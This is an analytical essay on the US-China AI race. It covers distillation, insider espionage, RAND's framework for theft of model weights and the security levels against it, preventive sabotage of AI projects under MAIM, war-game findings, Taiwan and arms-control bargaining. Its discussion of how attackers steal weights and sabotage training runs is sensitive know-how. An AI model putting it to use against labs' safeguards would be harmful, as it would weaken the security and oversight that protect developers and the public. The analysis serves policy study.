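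The agencies justify the word "core" by pointing to the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Scale is a poor measure of what a company learned. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so even ten billion distilled tokens would be less than a thousandth of that amount. But a small number of good answers can greatly improve a model in the last stages of training. DeepSeek showed this when it used about 800,000 examples, most of them generated with its own R1 model, to make much smaller models far better at mathematics and programming.

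Nobody has measured how much of China's progress comes from distillation. The Institute for Progress inferred its estimate of six and a half months from computing power. To measure the effect directly, a researcher would have to train the same model with and without the copied answers and compare the results. The Chinese companies could do this, but they have no reason to publish what they find.

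The agencies also do not allege that the Chinese government directed the campaigns, only that it was "likely" aware of them. Government orders would be better evidence of a national effort to reach AGI. If Beijing merely knew that companies were saving money by copying foreign products, the copying was mostly commercial competition.

American officials disagree about how dangerous distillation is. On the day the agencies warned that it threatened American leadership, the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the Chinese "can never get ahead of us" because they distil. ByteDance's founder made a similar point when he banned distillation. But a company could also use distillation to catch up cheaply and then improve the model with its own research.

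### What employees know

Research secrets would do more to help a follower overtake the leader. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, in a study RAND published in July 2026, give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers. If a rival had obtained this method before its inventors published it, the rival could have improved every language model it built from then on, even though it would not have had a finished model.

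Some of this value can be measured in computing power. The study cites an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, stealing all the methods of a leader seven months ahead would help a follower about as much as multiplying its computing power by 1.8. If the leader were two years ahead, the multiple would be eight. A seven-month gain would offset only a small part of the Chinese laboratories' roughly 16-fold disadvantage in computing power.

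That would change if AI accelerated research. If methods improved ten times as fast, seven months of secrets would in theory be worth more than a 400-fold increase in computing power. The trend could hardly continue that far, but the calculation shows how quickly the value of stealing secrets would grow in an intelligence explosion.

Secrets are also hard to protect. Many engineers need to know a new method to use it, and it may exist in computer code, internal documents and several people's memories. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts, who considered recruiting or deceiving employees highly feasible even for attackers with few resources. Some of the most important ideas in AI are simple enough for a researcher to give away in a casual conversation. The study found no strong link between how valuable an idea is and how easy it is to protect.

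In the clearest known case, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. While working at Google, Ding uploaded more than a thousand confidential documents about its AI supercomputers to a personal account. He was also building AI companies in China and told investors in Beijing that he could reproduce Google's design. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national-security publication, calls this the first American conviction for economic espionage involving AI.

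The article, whose writers sell secure communications systems, also presents the case as part of a strategy directed by the Communist Party's highest levels. Ding's conviction does not establish that the theft was part of such a strategy. It shows that a single employee could take many valuable documents from one of the world's richest technology companies. Such a theft has limits, though, because Ding still needed investors, engineers and chips to turn the documents into a working supercomputer.

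Jacob Coxon, a researcher at OpenAI and then at Anthropic until September 2026, said on a podcast that he was "90% sure" Chinese spies were already inside both companies. NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI* gives no evidence for this opinion. His more useful observation is that AI companies vet employees less strictly than defence contractors do. He wants compulsory background checks and perhaps restrictions on hiring foreigners.

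Background checks seem sensible, but restrictions based on nationality could help the follower. In 1950 the United States suspected Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology, of communist sympathies and withdrew his security clearance. He left for China in 1955 and became the central figure in its missile programme. An American laboratory that drives away talented Chinese researchers could likewise give its rivals more knowledge than a spy would.

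### What Soviet spies saved

The best-known theft of a research lead was from the Manhattan Project. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945. Theodore Hall, an American physicist also at Los Alamos, independently passed on information about the same design. On 29 August 1949 the Soviet Union tested a close copy of the bomb the United States had dropped on Nagasaki.

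Historians usually estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union one to two years. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), David Holloway judged that the Soviet Union could probably have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence about the American one. The first American test was in July 1945, so by that estimate the spies shortened the American lead from five or six years to about four.

They could not shorten it further because the Soviet Union had little uranium and had to find, mine and process more on a huge scale. Soviet scientists also repeated much of the American work, partly because Lavrentiy Beria, the secret police chief who oversaw the project, suspected that the stolen information might be false. Shortages of advanced chips would similarly limit China's use of stolen AI research.

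The Americans did not know how much of their lead they had lost. Shortly before the Soviet test in 1949, the CIA still thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. Today's leader could make the same mistake. If it plans to slow down for safety once it is two years ahead, but spies have secretly cut that lead to a few months, it may slow down too much for its own purposes, or discover the theft and abandon the plan in a panic.

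The comparison works best for research secrets, because Fuchs could give Moscow a description of a bomb but not a bomb. Stealing an AI model's weights would be more like stealing a finished bomb, and the thief could run as many copies of the model as its chips allowed.

### Stealing the weights

RAND's 2024 report identifies 38 ways to steal an AI company's model weights, from tricking employees out of their passwords to an armed break-in. It sets out five levels of security, each defined by the attackers it should be able to stop.

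| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Standard commercial security products and more than a password to log in |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, with reviews by outside experts |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Few people with access to the weights, and software that makes copying them difficult |
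| 4 | Most operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage, and hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network, and eight independent layers of security |

RAND's experts gave an amateur less than a 20% chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in the machine-learning software of a company with only basic defences. They gave the most capable states more than an 80% chance.

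Weights are in one way easier to protect than ideas, because a large model can fill terabytes. If the computers holding a two-terabyte model could send out only one megabyte per second, copying it would take about 23 days, and the company might notice in that time. Some of the experts thought such limits extremely useful and easy to combine with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive.

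The Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported on 4 December 2026 that security assessments had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level three (Daily Sabah, *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*). Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully" at level three, and that this was well below what they would need against China. Anthropic had acknowledged in August that its defences were insufficient against state hackers using advanced techniques (The Free Press Journal, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, 2026). The company said no leading AI developer had reached the necessary level. OpenAI said model security was one of its main priorities.

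No theft of either company's leading weights is publicly known. The Israeli news site Ynet notes that the Financial Times report contains no evidence of one. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly from another company, and cites incidents at Meta and the French company Mistral.

The lack of public evidence of theft is only slightly reassuring. National-security experts told RAND that the public never learned of the vast majority of advanced state attacks they knew about. The distillation campaigns are perhaps better evidence that the weights haven't been stolen, because Chinese companies would have much less reason to collect millions of answers through fraudulent accounts if they had the weights of the best American models. But an intelligence agency could have stolen the weights without sharing them with the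 companies, especially if it did not want the Americans to find out.

Even a successful theft would not immediately make China equal to the United States. A laboratory with a sixteenth of the computing power could run only about a sixteenth as many copies of the model. That would matter a lot if AI's military value came from having millions of artificial researchers. The stolen model would also go out of date as the leader built better ones, unless the thief could keep stealing them. Still, the thief could use the model to speed up its own research, and could remove any safeguards the developer had added.

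### What better security costs

The most effective protections interfere with the work that creates the lead. RAND expects level four to require "significantly more compromises on productivity", because a company must greatly reduce the ways to access its weights. Some of its experts wanted to limit access to a few dozen people. No one could yet reach level five in 2024, and RAND thought companies would probably need help from national-security agencies to do so.

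Protecting research secrets is even more disruptive. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend dividing information among teams so that few people know all of an important method. The highest levels of security would involve specially shielded buildings, government-style vetting, and restrictions on where researchers travel and whom they talk to. The Manhattan Project also had to choose between secrecy and open discussion. Leslie Groves, the general in charge, wanted scientists to know only what their own jobs required. Robert Oppenheimer allowed open discussion inside Los Alamos because it helped them solve problems, though it also helped Fuchs learn secrets that he passed to the Soviet Union.

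Measures against distillation can harm honest customers. The American agencies advise companies to alter the answers they give suspected copiers, for example by limiting the depth of reasoning, or to switch the suspects to weaker models without telling them. Companies will sometimes suspect the wrong people, and those customers will get worse answers than they paid for. Keeping the best model private would avoid this problem, but it would give a follower more reason to try to steal the weights.

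Anthropic is the clearest recent example of security work delaying a model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei repeated his call for a slower pace and announced that Anthropic had postponed training its next leading model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). The company has built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, fixed more than 18,000 security problems and started replacing outside software with its own. It had already moved dozens of employees to safety and security projects and is now moving more than 100 others.

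Anthropic will also use the six weeks to work on making the model behave reliably, so security is only part of the reason for the delay. Amodei described the delay as a precaution, not a response to an incident, and said that the company would extend it if progress was unsatisfactory by January. Smaller research projects are continuing, according to IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*, so the company will probably lose less than six weeks of progress.

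A six-week delay to improve security would use up about a fifth of a seven-month lead. If a theft would wipe out the whole lead, the delay is worthwhile when it reduces the chance of theft by more than about 20 percentage points. A smaller reduction could also be enough, because the same defences would protect later models. But this calculation covers only the lead over China, and a company also worries about its American competitors, who may not stop to improve their own security.

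Those competitors can also undermine the benefit to the country. Amodei notes that only a few months often separate the leading American companies. A foreign intelligence service that cannot get into the best-protected company could steal from another and still get a model nearly as good. Each company would then pay for its own security, but the national lead would be only about as safe as the least secure of the top laboratories. This is a good reason for the government to set a minimum security standard. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the laboratories "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

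### When speed helps the follower

A government that races without good security also helps its rival advance. Suppose the follower obtains each of the leader's advances *d* months late, through distillation, espionage or both. If the leader progresses at speed *v*, it will be ahead by *v* × *d*. With a seven-month delay and today's speed, its lead would be seven months of progress at the current rate.

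If the leader doubles its speed, its lead in capability doubles to 14 months' worth of current progress. But the follower is still seven months behind in time, and it now advances twice as fast too. Both sides would take half as long to reach AI that they might be unable to control. The leader could gain the same lead by doubling the delay to 14 months, without speeding up either side.

A real follower also does its own research and might lack the chips to copy everything, so faster progress could leave it further behind than this simple model implies. The model is most accurate for stolen weights, which are the easiest to copy. If repeated thefts cut the delay from seven months to one, the leader would have to move seven times as fast to restore its previous advantage, and a follower that kept stealing would soon move seven times as fast too.

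## Sabotage and preventive attack

Theft lets a follower share in the leader's progress, but it can fail, and a follower with too few chips might fall behind even with a copy of the leader's model. A government that expects second place to be permanent could also try to stop the leader from building AGI. It could sabotage the leader's AI projects, damaging them secretly or deniably, or attack them openly. An attack is preventive when a state makes it now because it expects to be weaker later.

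### Why the leader's promises would not help

War destroys lives and wealth, so two states can nearly always find some settlement that both would prefer to fighting. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives the commitment problem as one reason they sometimes fight anyway. A state that is about to become much stronger can offer its rival generous terms, but nothing will force it to keep them once it is stronger, so the rival may fight while it still has a chance. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) traces this problem to large, rapid shifts in power. If power shifts slowly, the rising state can avoid war by making concessions along the way, but if it shifts fast enough, the declining state stands to lose more than its rival could concede in time.

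Oscar Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* considers whether the United States could promise to leave China's government alone if it gained a decisive advantage. It is hard to see how Washington could bind itself in advance, since other states could no longer put pressure on it once it had that advantage. It could build the promise into the AI, which would refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and would block any attempt to create a new AI without the same rule. American leaders might not want to accept such a strict limit, and Chinese leaders would have to trust that the rule was really there.

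A simple calculation shows how strong the motive to attack can be. Suppose two states are competing for security and influence worth 1 in each period. If the follower fights now, it has a probability w of winning all of it permanently, but it loses c in every period because of the war. If it doesn't fight, the leader gets superintelligence next period and the follower is left with nothing. The discount factor d is how much the follower values each period relative to the one before.

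At best, peace gives the follower 1, because even a leader that conceded everything today would take it back next period. War is worth w − c on average in every period, which adds up to (w − c)/(1 − d). The follower therefore gains by attacking when

(w − c)/(1 − d) > 1.

With w = 0.4 and d = 0.95, attacking is the better choice whenever c is below 0.35. A state with only a 40% chance of winning the war would still start it if it expected losses from the fighting to be less than 35% of everything at stake.

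This result depends heavily on the assumption that the follower will be left with nothing. If it expected to keep a share s in every later period, it would attack only if w − c were greater than 1 − d + ds. With s at 0.3, the highest c at which it would attack falls from 0.35 to 0.065. Once s is above about 0.37, it would not attack even if c were zero. The leader can therefore prevent an attack by offering a modest share, as long as the follower believes it will get it. Fearon's more recent argument, that nuclear weapons would still protect a follower's survival, implies that s is well above zero.

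The risk of nuclear retaliation also greatly raises the follower's expected loss from attacking. Suppose the follower would lose 0.1 in every period from a conventional war and 5 more from a nuclear one, which is five times everything at stake. A 5% risk of nuclear retaliation would raise the expected loss to 0.35, and at any higher risk the follower would do better not to attack. Governments have held back from preventive attacks when the risk was much lower than this. In 1963 and 1964, American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme before China could test a bomb. President Johnson decided against it, even though China could not have retaliated with nuclear weapons.

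Katzke and Futerman explain why a follower might risk an attack anyway. American leaders would also want to avoid a nuclear war, so they might not start one over a limited attack on data centres or chip factories. If the follower thought such an attack would erase the American lead and the fighting would stay limited, it could expect losses below the threshold. Being able to use cyber or conventional weapons could therefore make the follower more likely to attack, because attacking would seem safer.

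Secrecy about how close the leader is to AGI can lead a follower to attack earlier. If the follower knew exactly when the shift in power would come, it could hold off until just before then, since the leader might fail on its own. Without that knowledge, it risks waiting too long.

### What players did in war games

No state has yet faced this choice over AI, so some researchers have asked people to act it out. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes a role-playing game called Intelligence Rising. Teams play the American and Chinese governments and companies such as Microsoft and Tencent, all trying to develop AI powerful enough to transform society. Three facilitators ran 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024.

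A typical game had eight to 12 players. Players across the games came from universities, think tanks, AI companies, student groups and insurers. Five larger games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI. At least 39 games included people who worked, or were training to work, in AI development or governance.

Each turn, the teams chose their actions without knowing the others' choices, and they could keep some actions secret. In "quite a few" games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from getting the most advanced AI. In one example, China and Tencent discover that Google's parent company, Alphabet, is close to getting it, and launch a joint cyber operation to halt its project or steal the result. Players used nuclear weapons in a few games. Theft of models or research secrets was among the most common events, and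 a successful theft late in the game could set off a conflict.

The experience made the facilitators much more worried about a war caused by fear of AI. They found that the runner-up was likely to feel justified in attacking if no treaty protected other states' autonomy after one side had won. They came to regard such a treaty as critical, but saw that a winner might break it, a commitment problem the players had run into on their own.

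These games are weak evidence of what governments would do. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe the number of attacks only as "quite a few". The three facilitators also helped design the game, decided what happened when players acted, and co-wrote the paper. They filled in a standard record for only 17 of the 43 games and relied partly on memory for the rest. Most games took place in Britain, in the United States or online, and none of the listed venues was in China. Many players were less comfortable playing Chinese leaders than Western ones. Players also know that the game will end in a few hours and that nobody will die, so they have less reason to be patient than a real government does.

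The games are better evidence that people who know something about AI find a preventive attack a natural move when they play the side that is behind. Several teams also often reached the most advanced AI on the same final turn, which doesn't fit the idea of a single winner.

### Mutual sabotage as a deterrent

Leaders might hold back if they think followers are likely to attack. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) builds a strategy on this idea. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organization, and Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google. Alexandr Wang had placed his "AI War" advertisement only weeks before the paper came out. The paper argues that any state trying to win outright should expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt.

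"Superintelligence Strategy" describes mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, in which states would disrupt a rival's dangerous AI project before it succeeded. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return. Unlike MAIM, mutual assured destruction works by retaliation after an attack.

The main trigger for sabotage in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) is an "intelligence recursion," in which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves. Hendrycks and Khoja draw the line there because a recursion could quickly turn a lead of months into an overwhelming advantage, and because it could cause a loss of control, which would threaten the leader's allies as much as its enemies.

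A worried state would begin with espionage. If it saw a threat, it could move to covert sabotage, then to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centres or their power supply. It could then widen the conflict to targets unrelated to AI. Strategists call such a sequence an escalation ladder, meant to give the other side several chances to back down before anyone uses missiles.

For the strategy to work, states would have to explain which AI projects they considered intolerable and keep discussing them as the technology changed. They would need to tie their threats to specific national interests, and add inspections over time so they did not have to rely on spies. They would also have to leave their own projects vulnerable. Delaney suggests that a government that favours MAIM should put data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, and avoid the highest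 level of cybersecurity.

That last condition conflicts with the case for protecting model weights. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes the requirement as security strong enough to keep AI from terrorists and other private groups, but weak enough for rival states to watch and sabotage each other's projects. This would be roughly level three on RAND's scale, close to where recent assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic. American AI may therefore, unintentionally, be about as vulnerable as MAIM requires, and every security improvement officials are now demanding would weaken the deterrent.

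Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, complain that the original paper is unclear about whether it predicts this standoff or recommends it. A defender of the paper replied in the comments that it does both. On this account, states already have the means and the motive to sabotage each other, and they should preserve that vulnerability because it discourages anyone from racing to dominance. It is possible to accept the prediction but reject the recommendation, since widespread sabotage might be likely but unsafe.

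### Seeing the threat in time

AI research is much harder to watch than approaching missiles, which radar and satellites can detect in a nuclear crisis. Jason Ross Arnold makes this objection in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), and Wildeford and Delaney add that a state might spread its computing across many sites or hide it underground. A foreign government might find it hard to assess even a project in plain view.

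David Abecassis takes the point further in *Refining MAIM* (2025), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about superintelligence. He notes that developers themselves struggle to predict what their next model will do, and that they can greatly improve a model after its main training is over. A foreign intelligence service would have to judge all this from a distance. Inspections would help, but Abecassis calls the reasoning circular, because MAIM is supposed to obtain inspections by threatening sabotage, and a state cannot make a precise threat until it can see what it is threatening.

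Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies already spy on rivals' technology. They point out that leading AI projects need data centres worth billions of dollars, which give off too much heat to hide easily. They also expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act.

The reply is convincing about the buildings but much less so about the work inside them. A government would need a source inside the company or its networks to tell whether the computers were running automated research or office software. Chinese intelligence may well have such sources today, but better security would remove them just as the question became urgent.

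Critics also doubt that anyone could tell when a state had crossed the line. AI already does part of AI research, and its share can grow a little each month. Strategists call this salami slicing, because no single step seems worth fighting over. The speed-up that Amodei reported in September 2026 falls short of a full recursion, but if such gains continued, nobody could say exactly when they amounted to one.

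Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work without an exact line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on vital infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tried to find out how destructive it would have to be. In a similar example from Delaney, Russia doesn't know exactly what one of its jets or drones would have to do for a NATO country to shoot it down, but the uncertainty still makes it more careful. If talks failed to make a limit clear, a mild act of sabotage could do so.

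Both examples involve unusual and plainly hostile acts, though. A country can easily avoid attacking a power grid, but an AI company moves closer to automated research through its ordinary business and loses customers to competitors if it stops. A rival might have to choose between attacking normal commercial work and waiting until it is too late.

MIRI proposes drawing the line much earlier, at advanced chip production or the concentration of computing power in large data centres. Other countries could see these more easily and would have more time to respond. But such a line would restrict the entire frontier AI industry, including its civilian uses, whereas MAIM was meant to let most AI development continue.

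### How long the damage would last

Abecassis argues that even if a rival sees the threat and acts, it would probably only slow the project down. Developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they might notice interference and could go back to an earlier saved version. The Stuxnet worm, built to destroy Iranian centrifuges for enriching uranium, probably affected only about 11% of those it could have. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis knew of, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI, and both continued more slowly.

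Hendrycks and Khoja think current AI projects are much easier to disrupt than this suggests, because they depend on a few enormous sites and on fragile supply chains for chips. A government could protect these projects, but that would take time and money it could otherwise spend on getting ahead. Delaney adds that China might not need to destroy anything, because American commanders might not dare to use a model in war if they suspected that Chinese hackers had tampered with it.

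*Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, an essay by Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr that Hendrycks and Khoja quote at length, raises a more basic problem: losing the project may not be enough of a punishment. A state that gives up its project because of a threat loses the same thing it would lose to sabotage, and by carrying on it has a chance of succeeding.

To illustrate the difficulty with invented numbers, suppose superintelligence is worth 100 to a state and trying to build it costs 5. Trying is then worthwhile unless sabotage has at least a 95% chance of success, and no saboteur could be that confident. If a failed attempt also brought a punishment worth 20, a 90% chance of successful sabotage would be enough to deter the state, because its expected gain would be only 10 and its expected loss 23 (5 for the attempt and 18 for the punishment). MIRI also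 concludes that, with a prize this large, states would have to threaten more than the AI project itself, and that such threats are more likely to lead to war.

Hendrycks and Khoja think MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined state. Sabotage could steer that state towards less dangerous methods and force it to spend more on protection. If the state pressed on, its rivals would at least know its intentions. Hendrycks and Khoja also expect the threat to lead to agreements under which a state that stopped would gain its rival's restraint in return. This is their best answer to Rehman and colleagues, who assume that a state gains nothing by stopping, but it makes MAIM depend on the cooperation that the threat was supposed to produce.

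Temporary damage could also matter more than critics allow. Sabotage that delayed American laboratories by seven months could erase their average lead over Chinese laboratories that kept working. Sabotage is therefore more promising as a way to catch up than as a way to keep everyone from building superintelligence. It would also give the United States a strong reason to sabotage Chinese laboratories in return.

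### Whether the fighting would stop there

A state's threat to sabotage AI projects is credible only if the state does not fear the response too much. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that China could meet this condition. The 2018 American nuclear policy review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and a missile strike on an American data centre would be even more provocative. Chinese leaders might rather risk American domination in the future than nuclear war now. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr argues that the threat behind MAIM is not credible because neither country could carry it out without using nuclear weapons.

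Defenders reply that a state could start with minor sabotage, which would show that it was serious and leave time to negotiate before the next step. They say nobody would begin with missiles. Hendrycks and Khoja say that many of these complaints are about racing to superintelligence. If a race would tempt rivals to attack anyway, escalating by agreed steps is better than a sudden war based on bad information.

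Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) has been compared to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force. Those efforts show that governments will attack a project they fear, but Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate, whereas the United States and China do. They have also never practised this kind of conflict, so neither knows which attacks the other would treat as an act of war.

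Better defences could push rivals towards more extreme threats. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that AI projects might become very resistant to cyberattack and covert sabotage, leaving rivals able to threaten only missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. A leader would create this risk if it protected its networks but left its buildings exposed.

Part of the disagreement is moral. Rehman and colleagues describe the threat to sabotage AI development as "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that seeking total dominance is the real aggression and that sabotage would be self-defence. Most governments now treat training an AI model as lawful business and bombing a data centre as an act of war. That could change if officials came to believe superintelligence threatened their country's survival, but the attacker and its target might not change their minds at the same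 time.

Delaney has put rough probabilities on the whole sequence:

- There is about a 70% chance that China will expect near-total loss of power if the United States alone develops superintelligence.
- If so, there is about a 60% chance that it will take action that delays American AI by at least six months.
- If that happens, there is about a 60% chance that the United States will back down.

Multiplying these estimates gives about a 25% chance of the outcome that MAIM predicts. They also imply a 42% chance that China seriously disrupts American AI, and a 17% chance that it does so and the United States refuses to back down. The figures deserve little trust, and Delaney presents them only as personal estimates. But anyone who accepts them has to count that 17% chance as a risk of racing, even if no government adopts MAIM.

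### When both sides sabotage

Root examines what happens if the United States and China can each sabotage the other. In the simplest version, each side chooses once whether to do so. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which defecting means sabotage, whereas in other models it means racing. Both sides sabotage, even though mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth.

Repeated play can make restraint stable in Abraham and colleagues' model, but it makes the rivalry less stable in Root's. Adding "wonder weapons" that an AI breakthrough might provide, or the option of striking first, also makes the rivalry in Root's model less stable.

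An invented example shows how Root's result can happen. Suppose each state gets a payoff of 3 in every period if neither sabotages the other, and 0 if both do. A state that sabotages alone gets 4, and its victim loses 1. If one act of sabotage would lead to permanent mutual sabotage, restraint is the better choice as long as a state values the next period at least a quarter as much as the present one. Now suppose each first act of sabotage also has a 30% chance of crippling the rival for good, after which the saboteur gets 10 in every period. Sabotage is then the better choice, however patient the state is. The threat of later retaliation does little to deter a state whose first strike might leave its rival unable to retaliate.

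A decisive advantage would have this effect. After an ordinary trade dispute or act of spying, both countries can still retaliate the next year. If AI offers a real chance of ending the contest, an attacker might escape the future retaliation that normally encourages restraint. In the example, if an attack had only a 10% chance of crippling the rival, restraint would still be possible for a state that valued the next period at least a third as much as the present one. Restraint therefore depends heavily on how decisive leaders think a successful attack would be.

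Root finds that both sides could prefer to cooperate on limiting the spread of AI when the model includes dangers that build up over time, such as misuse, loss of control and AI reaching more countries. As in Tan's model, though, a danger can change a state's choice only if the choice affects the danger. Shared fear of an accident would therefore do little to encourage cooperation unless sabotage and hurried rebuilding clearly made one more likely.

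### Taiwan

China has long claimed Taiwan as its territory, and the United States deliberately leaves it unclear whether it would defend the island. Taiwanese factories also make most of the world's most advanced chips, on which American AI companies depend. China therefore has two possible reasons to blockade or invade Taiwan: to enforce its territorial claim or to cut off those companies' chip supply. An American president could not be sure which reason was behind an attack or blockade.

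In about a third of the most recent games that Gruetzemacher and colleagues studied, China invaded Taiwan and seized its chip factories, mainly to gain computing power. American and other Western companies then progressed much more slowly than before. In some games, China restarted the factories and benefited from them. Across all the games, though, conflict over Taiwan was usually important but not decisive. Losing the chips slowed AI development and increased mistrust, but did not stop the race.

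The effect on the balance between the United States and China is hard to predict. American laboratories would keep their existing chips and most of their present advantage, but they would lose the steady supply of new chips. China would suffer as well, because it still gets much of its computing power from American chips, many of which are made in Taiwan. It also could not count on running captured factories, since they depend on foreign machines, parts and engineers.

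Tighter export controls change this calculation. While China can buy or rent chips from Taiwan's factories, it has a reason to keep them working. If it loses that access entirely, it gives up less by shutting them down, and it hurts the leader more than itself. The moderator of the Paris simulation warned about an invasion, which fits this reasoning. Access to chips is not China's only reason to hold off attacking, or even its main one, but export controls can weaken it.

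A war over Taiwan could also lead to attacks on AI projects. Delaney notes that attacks on American data centres would seem less outlandish if the United States and China were already fighting. Both countries would already be suffering most of the harm of war, so attacking AI projects would add much less harm than it would in peacetime. Fear of starting a war might therefore no longer deter attacks on the leader's laboratories.

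### Making an attack less attractive

Mueller's chapter in the volume by Kreps and colleagues groups the options of a leader that fears an attack into protecting AI projects so that attacks fail, threatening to retaliate, and reassuring or rewarding the rival so that it has less reason to attack. In the condition for a preventive attack, protection lowers the chance of success (w), the threat of retaliation raises the cost (c), and reassurance raises the share that the follower expects to keep (s).

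Protection makes sabotage harder and is the most natural choice for a country that intends to win. But a follower that sees the leader burying data centres may conclude that it must act before the work is finished. Retaliation works best against open attacks, because after covert sabotage the victim may not know whom to punish, or may punish the wrong country. Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy that combines protection and retaliation, in which the United States hardens its projects, hides their progress and commits itself to massive retaliation. They call it risky, though not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear limits.

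A threatened leader might also hurry. The Lowy Institute describes a "suicide region", in which each government knows that the technology is unsafe but launches it to keep the other from launching first. Fear of sabotage would add to that pressure, because a project might stop being a target once it is finished.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose that the United States protect itself, whoever is ahead in the race, by making its AI industry more resilient and preparing to counter new weapons that a rival's AI might produce. A country that expects to survive a rival's breakthrough has less reason to attack to prevent it.

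The same reasoning applies to China. If Chinese leaders trust that their nuclear forces would survive an American superintelligence, they expect to keep enough to make a preventive war pointless. American safety from attack therefore depends partly on China's confidence in its own deterrent, which is awkward for anyone seeking a decisive advantage. Each time an American leader says that AI will eliminate that deterrent, China expects to keep less and has less reason to wait.

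## Seeking an agreement with the rival

A leader can also reassure its rival by agreeing to limits on what both build. A government has reason to want such limits when it expects the race to go badly for it, but leaders and followers seldom expect that at the same time.

### When each side wants a deal

Suppose each state values winning the race safely at 100, losing it at 0, and a loss of control by either side at −200. An agreement that both keep is worth 50 to each. If the race has a 15% chance of ending in a loss of control, and the leader otherwise has a 60% chance of coming first, racing is worth 21 to the leader. It should race only if it puts its chance of coming first above about 94%. If it thinks the risk of a loss of control is 5%, that threshold falls to about 63%.

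The follower prefers the agreement in all these cases, because it will probably lose the race. The leader therefore learns very little from the follower's enthusiasm about whether the follower fears AI, and may suspect it of trying to stop a contest it is losing. Theft and sabotage can change the leader's mind. A leader with a 95% chance of coming first would narrowly prefer to race at the higher level of risk. If it learned that spies had cut its chance to 75%, racing would be worth only about 34, and it should want the agreement.

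Aschenbrenner proposes offering China a deal once the United States is certain to win the race. By then, however, an American government would have little reason to offer equal terms, and China would have little reason to believe it would honor them.

The lead also depends on the terms of the agreement. If both countries accept a ceiling on how capable their models may be, and the leader has just reached it, a follower seven months behind could catch up in about seven months. If both instead stopped where they were, the leader would stay ahead for as long as the agreement lasted. The gap would not grow, however, which could matter a lot to the follower if automated research is about to favour whoever has more chips. A deal that fixed each country's present share of computing power would suit the leader best, since American laboratories have far more of it.

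China would probably call such a deal unfair. The state newspaper Global Times makes the equivalent objection to nuclear talks in *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), describing negotiations with the United States and Russia as neither fair nor realistic while China's arsenal is so much smaller than theirs.

Each side can find a selfish motive in the other's offers. Before the September summit, Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted to discuss AI because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand (Asia Times, 2026). Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing quoted by Global Times, thinks the United States wants to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. Cui is probably right. In June, Treasury Secretary Bessent said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026), and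 he later led the American preparations for talks on AI.

### Three summits in 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. After the first meeting, both governments said they would build a constructive relationship of "strategic stability". Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared their accounts and found that they meant different things by it, with Washington presenting the summit as a set of deals and Beijing presenting it as a doctrine. Days later, Beijing confirmed that the two countries would hold a formal dialogue on governing AI, though this did not oblige either country to limit anything. Both were worried about terrorists and criminals misusing AI, according to South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026).

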